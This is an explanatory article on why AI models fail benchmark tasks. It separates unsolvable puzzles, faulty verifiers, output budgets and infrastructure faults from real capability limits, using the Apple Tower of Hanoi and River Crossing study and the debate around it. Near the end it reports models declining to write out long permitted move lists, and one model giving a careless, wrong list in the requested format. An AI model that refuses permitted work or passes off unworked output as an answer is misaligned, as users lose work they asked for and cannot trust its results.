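# How benchmark tasks are made harder, and how to tell an unsolvable task from a limit of the model

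## What a benchmark failure can mean

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure what an AI model can do and to compare models. Benchmarks for language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, range from school mathematics to logic puzzles and programming jobs that take a person hours. When models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, it no longer shows which model is better, so evaluators write harder tasks. Every model scores 0% on some of these, and the score alone doesn't show whether the models fell short or the task was at fault.

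Terminal-Bench 3 is a benchmark in which AI agents carry out technical work through a computer's command line. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) reports that no agent honestly passed one of its tasks, iron-codex, in 33 trials, although the task author's own solution passes. This evidence suggests that the task is possible but beyond the agents that tried it. By contrast, a 2025 Apple study of reasoning models included an impossible puzzle, in which six pairs of people must cross a river in a boat that holds three. The models scored zero, and *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that no other score was possible because the puzzle has no solution. The Apple team later dropped the instances with six or more pairs.

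Safety decisions can depend on whether a failure comes from a broken task or a limit of the model. METR, an organisation that assesses AI models for dangerous capabilities, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. Its staff then reviewed failed runs and found that some tasks were ambiguous or required tools the agent lacked. Excluding seven such tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. The change was small relative to the confidence interval (1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and did not alter METR's finding of low risk. But counting broken tasks as failures makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the worse error when assessing whether it could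 be dangerous. METR acknowledges that its correction is also biased, because staff looked for faulty tasks only among the failures.

Misreading a benchmark failure can lead researchers to put effort into the wrong problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found weaknesses in almost all of them. They warn that when a task is poorly linked to the ability it is meant to measure, the result can be badly supported scientific claims, misdirected research and policy without good evidence. The risk is especially high for all-fail tasks, which no tested model has passed legitimately, because people read them as a list of what AI cannot yet do.

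### Tasks, attempts and scores

An *instance* is one concrete case of a task. For example, Tower of Hanoi with eight disks is an instance of the Tower of Hanoi task, and its *problem size*, written N, is eight. The *solution length* is the smallest number of moves or steps that solves the instance.

A *verifier* is the program or rule that decides whether an answer passes. *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), used a simulator for each puzzle. The simulator plays the model's moves one at a time, checks each against the rules and compares the final position with the goal. It accepts any legal route, not only the shortest, but one illegal move fails the whole attempt. For programming tasks, the verifier is usually a set of tests that run on the files the agent leaves behind.

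A *reference solution* is the task author's solution, which evaluators run to show that at least one answer passes the verifier. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also run an empty submission, which should fail. Even if the reference solution passes, the verifier may reject other correct solutions.

The *pass rate* is the share of attempts that pass. Because a model's output varies between runs, evaluators also use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model passes a task half the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@3 is 87.5%.

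Language models read and write text in *tokens*, chunks that are often a word or part of a word. The *output budget* is the largest number of tokens a model may generate in one attempt. It includes the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer.

The *harness* is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that a test of an agent is always a test of the model and harness together. A small mismatch between the two can make an attempt fail. The guideline *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) mentions a case in which GPT-5 kept opening nano, a text editor it could not operate.

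### Three ways to make a task harder

Evaluators can make a task harder by requiring more correct steps, adding objects or questions, or tightening limits on resources such as output length. For example, they can add disks to Tower of Hanoi, add people to a river-crossing puzzle, or put several problems in one prompt and give credit only if every answer is right. In practice these changes overlap. An extra disk in Tower of Hanoi also roughly doubles the number of moves, and the longer answer uses more of a fixed output budget.

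"Resources" covers two different things. The boat that holds three is part of the problem. It helps determine which answers are correct and limits every solver equally. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the river puzzle with N pairs and a boat for k people has a solution only when k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three is therefore enough for up to five pairs, but six pairs need a boat for at least four, however long the solver thinks.

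Limits on tokens, time and memory don't change which answers are correct, but they can put all of those answers out of the solver's reach. Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks has a solution of 32,767 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the full list takes roughly 328,000 tokens, about five times the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model under that limit cannot write out the list, however well it understands the puzzle. Budgets vary widely between tests. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

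Restrictions on what an agent may do on a computer limit the solver, but they can also make the task unsolvable. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents under security policies of varying strictness, treats a task as blocked by design when the policy forbids an action that the task requires, which leaves no permitted solution. To catch such cases, the evaluators replay the reference solution under the strictest policy before they interpret any agent's result.

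### Four puzzles

Much of the dispute over failures on larger instances concerns the four puzzles in the Apple study. Their rules are simple, and each puzzle grows with N in a different way.

**Tower of Hanoi** has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must bring the whole stack to the third peg. Each move shifts a single disk, which has to be the uppermost on its peg, and no disk may ever rest on one smaller than itself. With three disks it takes seven moves:

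1. Small disk to the third peg.
2. Middle disk to the second peg.
3. Small disk to the second peg, on top of the middle one.
4. Large disk to the third peg.
5. Small disk to the first peg.
6. Middle disk to the third peg.
7. Small disk to the third peg.

With three disks, the largest can move only when the other two are on the spare peg. With N disks, a solver likewise moves the smaller N − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the N − 1 disks back on top of it. If L(N) is the solution length, then L(N) = 2L(N − 1) + 1, and since L(1) = 1, this gives L(N) = 2^N − 1. The procedure works for every N, so Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, which is why *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only this puzzle.

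**Checker Jumping** is played on a line of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue checkers on the right and one empty square between them. The two colours must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump forward into it over one checker of the other colour, but it can never move backward. The solution takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves. Each of the 2N checkers has to travel N + 1 squares, so together they travel 2N(N + 1) squares. Every red checker must pass every blue one, which takes N^2 jumps of two squares each. The remaining 2N squares are covered by slides of one square each, so the total is N^2 + 2N moves, which equals (N + 1)^2 − 1.

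In **River Crossing**, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds at most k people and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues set k = 2 for two and three pairs and k = 3 for four or more. Two pairs need five crossings and three pairs need eleven. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) notes that the number of crossings has no single formula in N because it depends on both N and k. Shojaee and colleagues describe its growth as close to linear.

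**Blocks World** asks the solver to rearrange stacks of labelled blocks, moving one block at a time from the top of a stack. In the Apple version, the blocks start in two stacks, with a third position empty, and must end up interleaved in the first stack. The four-block puzzle starts with B on A in the first stack and D on C in the second, and the goal is D, B, C, A from the bottom up. This can be done in seven moves by putting B on D, A in the empty position and B on A, then moving D, B, C and A in turn to the first stack.

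| Puzzle | What N counts | Solution length | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 | 7 moves at N = 3; 255 at N = 8; 1,023 at N = 10 |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (N + 1)^2 − 1 | 15 moves at N = 3; 80 at N = 8; 120 at N = 10 |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | roughly linear | 5 moves at N = 2 and 11 at N = 3, with a boat for two |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly linear | 7 moves for the four-block case above |

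### Causes of a zero

A score of zero on any of these puzzles, or on a programming task, can come about in at least five ways.

| Cause | What happened | What the zero implies |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | The task has a solution, the grading is fair and resources suffice, but the model still fails. | Evidence about the model. The task is worth keeping, and a better model may pass it. |
| No solution | No answer satisfies the stated rules. | No evidence about solving ability. Evaluators should remove the task, or give credit for recognising that it is impossible. |
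| Faulty instructions or verifier | The task omits something the grader checks, or the grader rejects correct work. | No verdict until someone repairs the task and runs it again. |
| Exhausted budget | Tokens or time ran out before the model finished. | The model fails within that budget. A larger budget or a shorter answer format may change the result. |
| Infrastructure failure | The environment, network or model service broke down. | No evidence about the model. The attempt needs repeating. |

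Terminal-Bench 3 has a clear case of the last kind. Agents score 0% on both pipeline-tied-weights and iron-codex, but Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found that all 18 ordinary attempts at pipeline-tied-weights ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantive work.

Faults in instructions are harder to see from outside. Anthropic's engineers describe tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for it in a specific place, so an agent can write a perfect script and still fail. Verifiers also have bugs. *Veritas* (2026) ran counterexamples for 70 suspected verifier defects and confirmed 36. Another 31 remained undecided because the reference solution did not earn full marks in the audit environment. Format requirements can also cause failures, and 21.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require a specific output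 format that may itself be difficult for models to produce.

Evaluators can identify runs that exhausted their budget by recording when each run stopped. *Permission Denied* classifies a failed run as a timeout if it used at least 95% of the allotted time, as an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth of that task's runs, and otherwise as a wrong solution.

How often a score of zero reflects a capability limit depends on the tasks. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a frontier model fails all of many attempts, say a hundred, the task is usually broken. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues checked 125 tasks that agents had failed on every attempt and found 78 plausibly hard. These findings are compatible because Terminal-Bench 3's reviewers look for tasks that current agents fail, so a high share of hard ones is expected. For most of the 78, the evidence that the task can be solved is a single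 successful run of the reference solution. Even when a task passes every check, agents may fail at something other than the intended difficulty, such as installing software.

A failure can also have more than one cause. Shojaee and colleagues report that most of their models already failed River Crossing at three pairs, which can be solved in eleven moves. A model that fails there would probably have scored zero at six pairs even if the boat had been large enough to make the puzzle solvable.

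Four readings compete to explain *collapse*, a fall in accuracy to zero or near zero once problem size passes some value, and the all-fail tasks that resemble it:

- Shojaee and colleagues hold that collapse on larger puzzles exposes a limit in how the models reason.
- Lawsen holds that the models know how to solve the puzzle but stop short of writing out, or have no room to write out, a very long answer.
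- On the accumulated-error reading, a small and steady chance of a slip at each step is enough to make long tasks fail.
- On the remaining reading the fault lies in the task, which has no solution or whose instructions, environment or verifier do not work.

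## The case that collapse on larger puzzles shows a limit of the models

*The Illusion of Thinking* is about reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In the paper, Shojaee and colleagues argue that these models don't learn methods that carry over from small instances of a puzzle to larger ones. The procedure for Tower of Hanoi is the same at every size, so a model that had learned it should keep solving the puzzle as it grows, perhaps with the odd mistake. In their experiments at Apple, accuracy collapsed on all four puzzles as the puzzles got larger.

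Such a fall could have simpler explanations. The models might have had too few attempts or tokens, not known the method, or answered in the wrong format. The revised version of the paper, which also replies to critics, includes a control or an experiment for each of these explanations.

### How the study worked

Shojaee and colleagues turned to puzzles because mathematics benchmarks had given them an ambiguous result. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning models did about as well as their ordinary versions when both had the same total number of tokens. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and their lead was larger on the 2025 examination. The lead might have grown because harder problems reward reasoning, or because the models had seen the older problems in training. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024,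 so the later examination was probably not harder, which makes prior exposure a serious possibility. With a puzzle, the experimenter can increase the size step by step while keeping everything else the same.

The main comparison pairs Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking against the same model without it, and DeepSeek-R1 against its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The accuracy tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini, at two levels of reasoning effort, and a smaller DeepSeek model. The Claude and DeepSeek models could generate up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The prompt asked for the complete list of moves in the final answer and in any solution the model considered while reasoning. The simulators could therefore check all of these solutions and record the first illegal move in each.

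Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses in the requested format, so that formatting mistakes wouldn't count as failures to reason. But this filter changes the number of responses used to calculate each point on their curves. They report that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 18.2% on Tower of Hanoi with eight disks and 44.1% on Blocks World with four blocks. With 25 responses, each success would add 4 percentage points, so neither accuracy can come from 25 responses. The paper doesn't give the actual counts.

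### Three regimes

On small instances, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium instances, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both scored zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. On the other puzzles, they collapsed at much shorter solutions, with four checkers of each colour in Checker Jumping (24 moves) and, for most models, three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves).

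The paired design addresses the objection that more attempts would have produced a solution. Answers without written-out reasoning are shorter, so a model can make more attempts with the same number of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues therefore compared pass@k for each pair at equal token totals. On the largest instances, neither long reasoning nor extra attempts helped.

Shojaee and colleagues also counted the reasoning models' thinking tokens. The count rose with problem size at first, then fell near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most of the token budget was unused. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They interpreted it as a limit on these models' ability to use extra computation. The drop is evidence against the idea that the models ran out of tokens, but it doesn't explain why the reasoning gets shorter. A learned habit of cutting long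 answers short would produce the same curve.

The candidate solutions in Claude's reasoning also help rule out the possibility that it found the right answer and then made a mistake writing it out. On small puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. With five to seven disks, later candidates were somewhat more accurate than earlier ones. With eight or more disks, nearly all candidates were wrong at every stage of the reasoning.

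In one published reasoning trace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempts River Crossing with only two pairs, which takes five crossings. It wrongly reports a broken rule three times, misses a real violation on the third crossing and then declares its illegal answer correct. The prompt included a valid solution for two pairs as an example of the answer format. A single trace can't establish how often this happens, but the puzzle's length did not cause these errors. In another trace, the model immediately solves Tower of Hanoi with two disks and then repeats the same solution six times. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model twice returns to a line of the prompt that appears garbled where the model quotes it, so faulty instructions may explain some of the repetition.

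### Supplying the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues added the standard procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. If the models had failed because they couldn't work out a method, giving them one should have helped.

Critics replied that the models had probably memorised this procedure already, so the pseudocode added nothing. The revised paper repeats the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar and has shorter solutions. Providing the procedure again produced no meaningful gain. Shojaee and colleagues had expected a gain on both puzzles, because they thought finding a solution should take far more computation than carrying it out. They conclude that the models are limited in following logical steps as well as in devising them.

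The expectation behind this argument is doubtful for Tower of Hanoi. The method is short and well known, and nearly all the work is in applying it. With eight disks, the procedure runs 255 times, nested up to eight levels deep, and the model still has to write 255 moves. The experiment is good evidence that the models knew the method and failed in carrying it out, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

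The Checker Jumping pseudocode is a different kind of aid because it describes how to search for the solution rather than which moves to make. It tries every forward move of every checker and backs up whenever it reaches a dead end. A model following it literally would have to carry out the search and keep track of abandoned branches, which is most of the work of solving the puzzle unaided. The lack of a gain from this pseudocode is therefore poor evidence that models can't follow prescribed steps.

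In a later paper, *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a strategy for Checker Jumping that requires no backtracking. They described the board patterns that lead to a dead end and told the models to make any legal move that avoids them. They then distinguished errors in choosing a move from errors in writing down the board after a correct move. Most of the errors OpenAI's o4-mini made on Checker Jumping were miswritten boards, while most of its errors on Tower of Hanoi were wrong moves. With thirteen checkers of each colour, o4-mini tended to drop one red checker from a long row of reds, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue to a long row of blues.

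These results support the claim that a model can fail to carry out a method even when it has the method. But losing count in a row of identical letters is a much narrower fault than being unable to follow a procedure. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering each checker would reduce these miscounts, but they left that test for later work.

### Errors long before the end

The position of the first wrong move most directly counters the suggestion that models ran out of space. The paper reports that in Tower of Hanoi, the first error typically came at around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks, and at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. Lawsen estimates that 100 moves take only about 1,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also removed instances with more than twelve disks from the revised paper, so that their argument would not depend on the longest answers.

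A small chance of a slip on every move could also produce an early first error. The paper argues against this explanation with two observations. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed with random sampling switched off, and Claude sometimes made its first error earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

The short puzzles are better evidence of a limit than Tower of Hanoi is. In River Crossing with three pairs, six people and a boat can each be on one of two banks, which gives 2^7 = 128 arrangements, many of them against the rules. Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour has nine squares and 630 possible boards. A simple program could search all of either puzzle almost instantly. Yet in River Crossing the models' first error came as early as the fourth crossing, which can't plausibly be explained by running out of output tokens or by many small slips adding up.

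### Forerunners

The argument predates reasoning models. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues argued that language models are limited on compositional tasks, which require combining many simple steps. One of their tasks gives the model a list of numbers and asks it to select those with the largest possible sum without selecting any two neighbours. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) returns to this task with detailed pseudocode in the prompt. Accuracy still falls as the list gets longer, but the paper attributes this to an accumulation of small random errors.

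Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues studied the same question using planning problems, including Blocks World. They published a benchmark in 2022, in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, and in 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Shojaee and colleagues cite the large improvement over earlier models found in that test. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew the opposite lesson from an analysis by Kambhampati's group, in which o1 did acceptably on small problems but its performance collapsed on bigger ones. The two readings are compatible, and together they fit the pattern Apple later reported, in which a reasoning model does better than its predecessors until the problem reaches a certain size.

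### Marcus's defence of the study

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, became the study's most prominent defender. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he connects the study to an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise well within the range of their training data and badly outside it. On this view, a model that solves Tower of Hanoi with four disks has learned to approximate the procedure on familiar cases. Its success on an easy test then misleads people into thinking it has a general solution.

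Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes on Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, so failure at that size can't show that a system doesn't reason. He answers that people build computers to carry out long, tedious calculations reliably, and that a machine with gigabytes of memory shouldn't lose track as a person does. This changes the claim from one about the nature of reasoning to one about reliability. Mirzadeh, who led the Apple study jointly with Shojaee, holds to the stronger claim. In a message that Marcus quotes, he denies that the argument assumes humans have no limits. He cites the reasoning traces and the experiment in which the models were given the algorithm, and concludes that the models' process is not logical.

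In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus answers objections to the study by Shojaee and colleagues. He accepts that the move list for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles would be too long for some models to write out, and thinks they should have dealt with this from the start. But the models already failed with eight disks, where the 255 moves fit easily within their output limits. To the objection that the models can solve the puzzles by writing code, he replies that a teacher who asks students to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to test their understanding.

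His reply to the prediction that bigger models would do better is more important for anyone who uses benchmarks. He agrees that they might, but some models succeeded with six disks and collapsed by eight, and nobody could have predicted that from the six-disk results. If nobody can say in advance which model is big enough for which problem, each new size and each variant needs its own test. The Apple data support this point well, and it holds wherever the collapse happens and whatever causes it.

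Marcus goes further and takes the results as evidence that language models are not a direct route to artificial general intelligence. Four puzzles alone can't support that conclusion, and he also relies on dozens of earlier papers that he believes point the same way. The programmer Simon Willison sets that question aside in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a short commentary on Marcus's post. He cares about whether the models have useful applications now, and he thinks they do, whether or not they can solve Tower of Hanoi.

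### Newer models on the same puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues tested models from early 2025. The closest thing to a rerun with newer models is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026), which uses nine types of puzzle, including three from Shojaee and colleagues. The study tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Shojaee and colleagues had also tested. It reports results by difficulty level, from 1 to 6, rather than by number of disks or checkers.

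| Puzzle | Collapse in Shojaee and colleagues, 2025 | Results in Utsho and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Begins at seven or eight disks | All six models pass Levels 1 and 2. At Level 4 only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 survive. |
| Checker Jumping | Four checkers of each colour | Several models collapse at Level 2 and nearly all by Levels 5 and 6. GPT-5 Pro lasts longest. |
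| River Crossing | Three pairs, for most models | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remain stable throughout. The others often collapse from Level 2 on. |

Newer models still fail once the puzzles get large enough, but when tested on the same instances, the strongest of them solve larger puzzles than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No model is best on every puzzle. GPT-5 Pro does well on River Crossing and collapses on Tower of Hanoi at Level 4, while DeepSeek V3.2 does well on Tower of Hanoi and collapses on River Crossing.

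The way the puzzles were run and scored makes these results less certain. Utsho and colleagues record a "collapse" when a model returns no complete, readable solution within its budget, and a "fail" when it returns a wrong one. GPT-5 Pro's collapse on Tower of Hanoi may therefore mean that it produced no full list of moves. The researchers also didn't raise the budget for harder levels. The verifier for Checker Jumping checks that a jump passes over a checker, but not that the checker is of the other colour. It could accept an illegal solution, so success on this puzzle may be overstated.

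*A model of errors in transformers* tests Tower of Hanoi in a form that makes memorised answers useless. The ten disks carry randomly assigned labels, and the model has to give only the first c moves of the solution. Accuracy collapses as c increases, as it did in the Apple study, even though the number of disks never changes. Asking for a longer answer is therefore enough to cause the collapse, without making the puzzle larger.

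Models can solve much larger instances when software divides up the work. Pushkin and Abbé asked the model for each move of Checker Jumping in a separate call that contained only the strategy and the current board. When repeated answers disagreed, they had the model predict eight moves ahead from the current and previous boards, and took a vote. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with thirteen checkers of each colour (195 moves) in 76% of runs, and GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved puzzles with seventeen of each colour (323 moves) in 80%. The GPT-5.2 runs used about 43.5 million tokens per solution, about 680 times the token budget in the Apple study.

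These rates describe a model and its harness together, so they don't contradict a collapse within a single response. Without the lookahead, the models had error rates above 50% on a few boards, so voting selected the wrong answer. These boards were largely different for each model. Pushkin and Abbé conclude that the remaining obstacle comes from each model's behaviour, not from a universal limit set by the task.

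None of these tests includes models released after April 2026.

### From a collapse to a fundamental barrier

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The caution is warranted because their data cover a handful of models over a range of puzzle sizes. A fundamental barrier would have to persist when developers improve training or build larger models, and results from a single set of models can't show that. Finding that every later model also collapses at some size wouldn't be enough either, since any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will fail on a long enough task. The relevant evidence is how far the point of collapse moves from one generation to the next, measured on identical instances with the same budget and prompt. Utsho and colleagues come closest to this comparison by including Claude 3.7 Sonnet,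 and the point of collapse appears to move substantially on River Crossing.

A sudden fall in accuracy is sometimes taken as evidence of a limit in itself. Utsho and colleagues propose that genuine reasoning should degrade gradually as problems grow, while pattern matching should fail suddenly. But they also put the chance of completing a solution of L steps at roughly p^L, where p is the chance of getting each step right, and each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi doubles L. A solver that applies the correct method with a small, constant error rate would therefore show a sharp fall too. They also define the point of collapse as the steepest part of the accuracy curve, so even a gradual decline would have one.

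Extending the conclusion from puzzles to reasoning in general requires separate evidence. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning tasks, and that they couldn't examine the internals of most of the models because they had only API access. Without a known mechanism, there is no reason to assume that the four collapses have a common cause. In Checker Jumping, models miscount rows of identical checkers, which suggests that at least part of that collapse has a cause specific to that puzzle.

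Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write out the 31 moves of Tower of Hanoi with five disks but not the 11 crossings of River Crossing with three pairs. "The Illusion of Thinking" suggests that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models saw few of them in training. This explanation fits Marcus's argument about training data, but it conflicts with the choice of puzzles as a way to avoid the effects of prior exposure. It also makes the limit look less fundamental, because developers can add examples. To test whether scarcity explains the failure, researchers could train a model on many River Crossing puzzles with two to four pairs and then test it with five, which is still solvable with a boat that holds three. If accuracy collapsed at five pairs despite that training, scarcity of examples would not explain the failure, and the case for a limit on generalisation would be much stronger.

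## The case that answer format and output length cause the collapse

The Apple study required models to write out every move of a solution, a list that roughly doubles in length with each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi. A model could therefore have a correct method for solving the puzzle and still fail, either because the list didn't fit in its output budget or because it cut the list short. Critics made both arguments within days of the paper's release. Some also proposed testing whether the model can write a short program that prints the moves.

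### Lawsen's comment and its correction

Alex Lawsen published the best-known reply on 10 June 2025. The first version listed Lawsen and "C. Opus" of Anthropic as authors. "C. Opus" was Claude Opus 4, which had written part of the text. The corrected version credits the model in a note on contributions.

The news site The Decoder reported that Lawsen later said he had meant the comment as a joke and that it was full of errors. To explain why so many readers took it seriously, Lawsen said a researcher had told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about that quality (quoted in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the comment an "error-ridden joke" that AI enthusiasts were passing around as a refutation.

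How the comment came about doesn't settle whether its points are right. Lawsen was right about the unsolvable river puzzle, but his first calculation of token use was wrong. It assumed five tokens per move and also assumed that the model had to write the whole sequence again at every step, so the cost grew with the square of the number of moves:

T(N) ≈ 5(2^N − 1)^2 + C

Here T(N) is the number of tokens needed for N disks and C is a fixed overhead. Lawsen concluded that 64,000 tokens were enough for only seven or eight disks. The comment was persuasive because the models collapsed at about that size. But the formula assumes that the list is repeated after every move, and the prompt requires it only once per solution. The formula also doesn't give the stated limit, since seven disks would take 5 × 127^2 = 80,645 tokens. For eight disks it gives 325,125 tokens, yet DeepSeek-R1 sometimes solved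 that puzzle with a limit of 64,000.

The corrected comment allows ten tokens per move and counts the list of moves once. It acknowledges that the earlier figure of five tokens was a mistake and that the models collapse before a full answer would reach the limit.

### How many disks fit in the budget

At ten tokens per move, one complete list takes about 10(2^N − 1) tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one complete list | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
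|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 3 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |

The last column matters because a model may write the list in its reasoning and again in its answer. With eight disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had room for 25 copies of the list. With twelve, it had room for one list but not for both a draft and a final copy, so the budget may have caused some failures at that size. With thirteen, a complete answer could not fit. The revised Apple paper stops at twelve disks, which excludes all the answers that could not fit, but it still shows the collapse at seven or eight disks.

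The exact number of tokens per move makes little difference. Each added disk doubles the list of moves, so halving the tokens per move makes room for only one more disk. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate eight tokens per move and also find that the answer stops fitting at thirteen disks. They claim this matches the reported failures, although the collapse began well below that size. They add that reasoning uses 10,000 to 20,000 tokens before the answer begins, which should lower the limit further. But with 20,000 tokens set aside for reasoning, the remaining 44,000 still hold the list for twelve disks.

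In a more direct check, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su and colleagues asked models for complete solutions with up to eight disks and gave them a budget of 30,000 tokens. No response reached that limit, but accuracy still collapsed, so a hard cut-off can't explain the failures at eight disks.

### Stopping before the end

The argument then has to rest on how models behave when they face a long answer. Lawsen distinguishes a model that can't solve a puzzle from one that chooses not to list every move, and he objects that an automatic verifier scores both as zero. His evidence is one output from another person's replication. In it, a model stops partway through Tower of Hanoi and writes that the pattern continues and that it wants to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen takes this to mean that the model understood the solution, but a model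 can write that a pattern continues without being able to continue it correctly.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, found stronger evidence when he reran the Tower of Hanoi test (Chan 2025, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a manual solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list in the requested format without working through the moves. Claude Opus 4, in Anthropic's chat application, regularly refused to attempt the list, and with ten disks it called the task "extremely tedious and error prone".

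This behaviour would explain why the models' reasoning got shorter near the point of collapse. Chan considers it good judgement, since the model avoids thousands of steps in which it might make a mistake. Khan and colleagues compare it to how people tend to give up on a problem once they see they can't solve it.

Shojaee and colleagues reply to the output-limit argument by pointing out that the first wrong move comes long before the list would fill the budget. They also found that with eight or more disks, the ordinary models sometimes got further than the reasoning models before making a mistake, which they take as further evidence that the failures don't come from too little room or computation. Both findings are good evidence against the claim that the budget cut the models off, but they don't rule out Chan's explanation. A list that a model writes without working through the moves will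 also go wrong early, and a reasoning model that skips that work would have little advantage over an ordinary one.

The Apple team's filter for correctly formatted responses may also have affected how such behaviour appears in the results. It would probably have removed a plain refusal but kept a careless list in the right format, which would then have counted as a failure.

But giving up can explain only part of the collapse. Chan describes models giving up at nine or more disks, and they were already failing at seven or eight. Giving up is even less likely to explain the failures on River Crossing with three pairs, where the whole answer is eleven crossings. For the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles, researchers could settle this by sorting the failed responses by whether they contain an explicit refusal to work through the moves. If the responses without a refusal also went wrong early, giving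 up would not be the main cause. Neither Chan nor Lawsen counts these refusals.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

Another way to test the explanation is to request so few moves at a time that the model has no reason to stop. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council did this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the model the current position, asked for a small, fixed number of moves, and started the next request from the resulting position. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks.

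Success fell as the number of disks grew, and Gemini failed consistently from about eight disks. No single request called for a long answer, so the output budget or a tendency to avoid long lists can't easily explain these failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that output limits only partly explain the original failures and that the models also have trouble with the puzzle itself.

Their experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Splitting up the answer leaves the total number of moves unchanged, so small errors can still add up, as the accumulated-error reading predicts. Ten trials per size also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will still fail all ten about once in eighteen. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compared Gemini with the Apple study's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1,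 whose results they estimated from published graphs. Without results for Gemini writing the whole list at once, nobody can tell how much the smaller requests helped or hurt it.

The number of tokens Gemini used per request rose with the number of disks, then dropped when it began to fail. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the model gives up when it judges a puzzle too hard. If so, the length of the answer isn't the cause, since each answer was short. But the drop could also come from averaging, because runs that fail early contribute only their opening requests, which may take fewer tokens than later ones.

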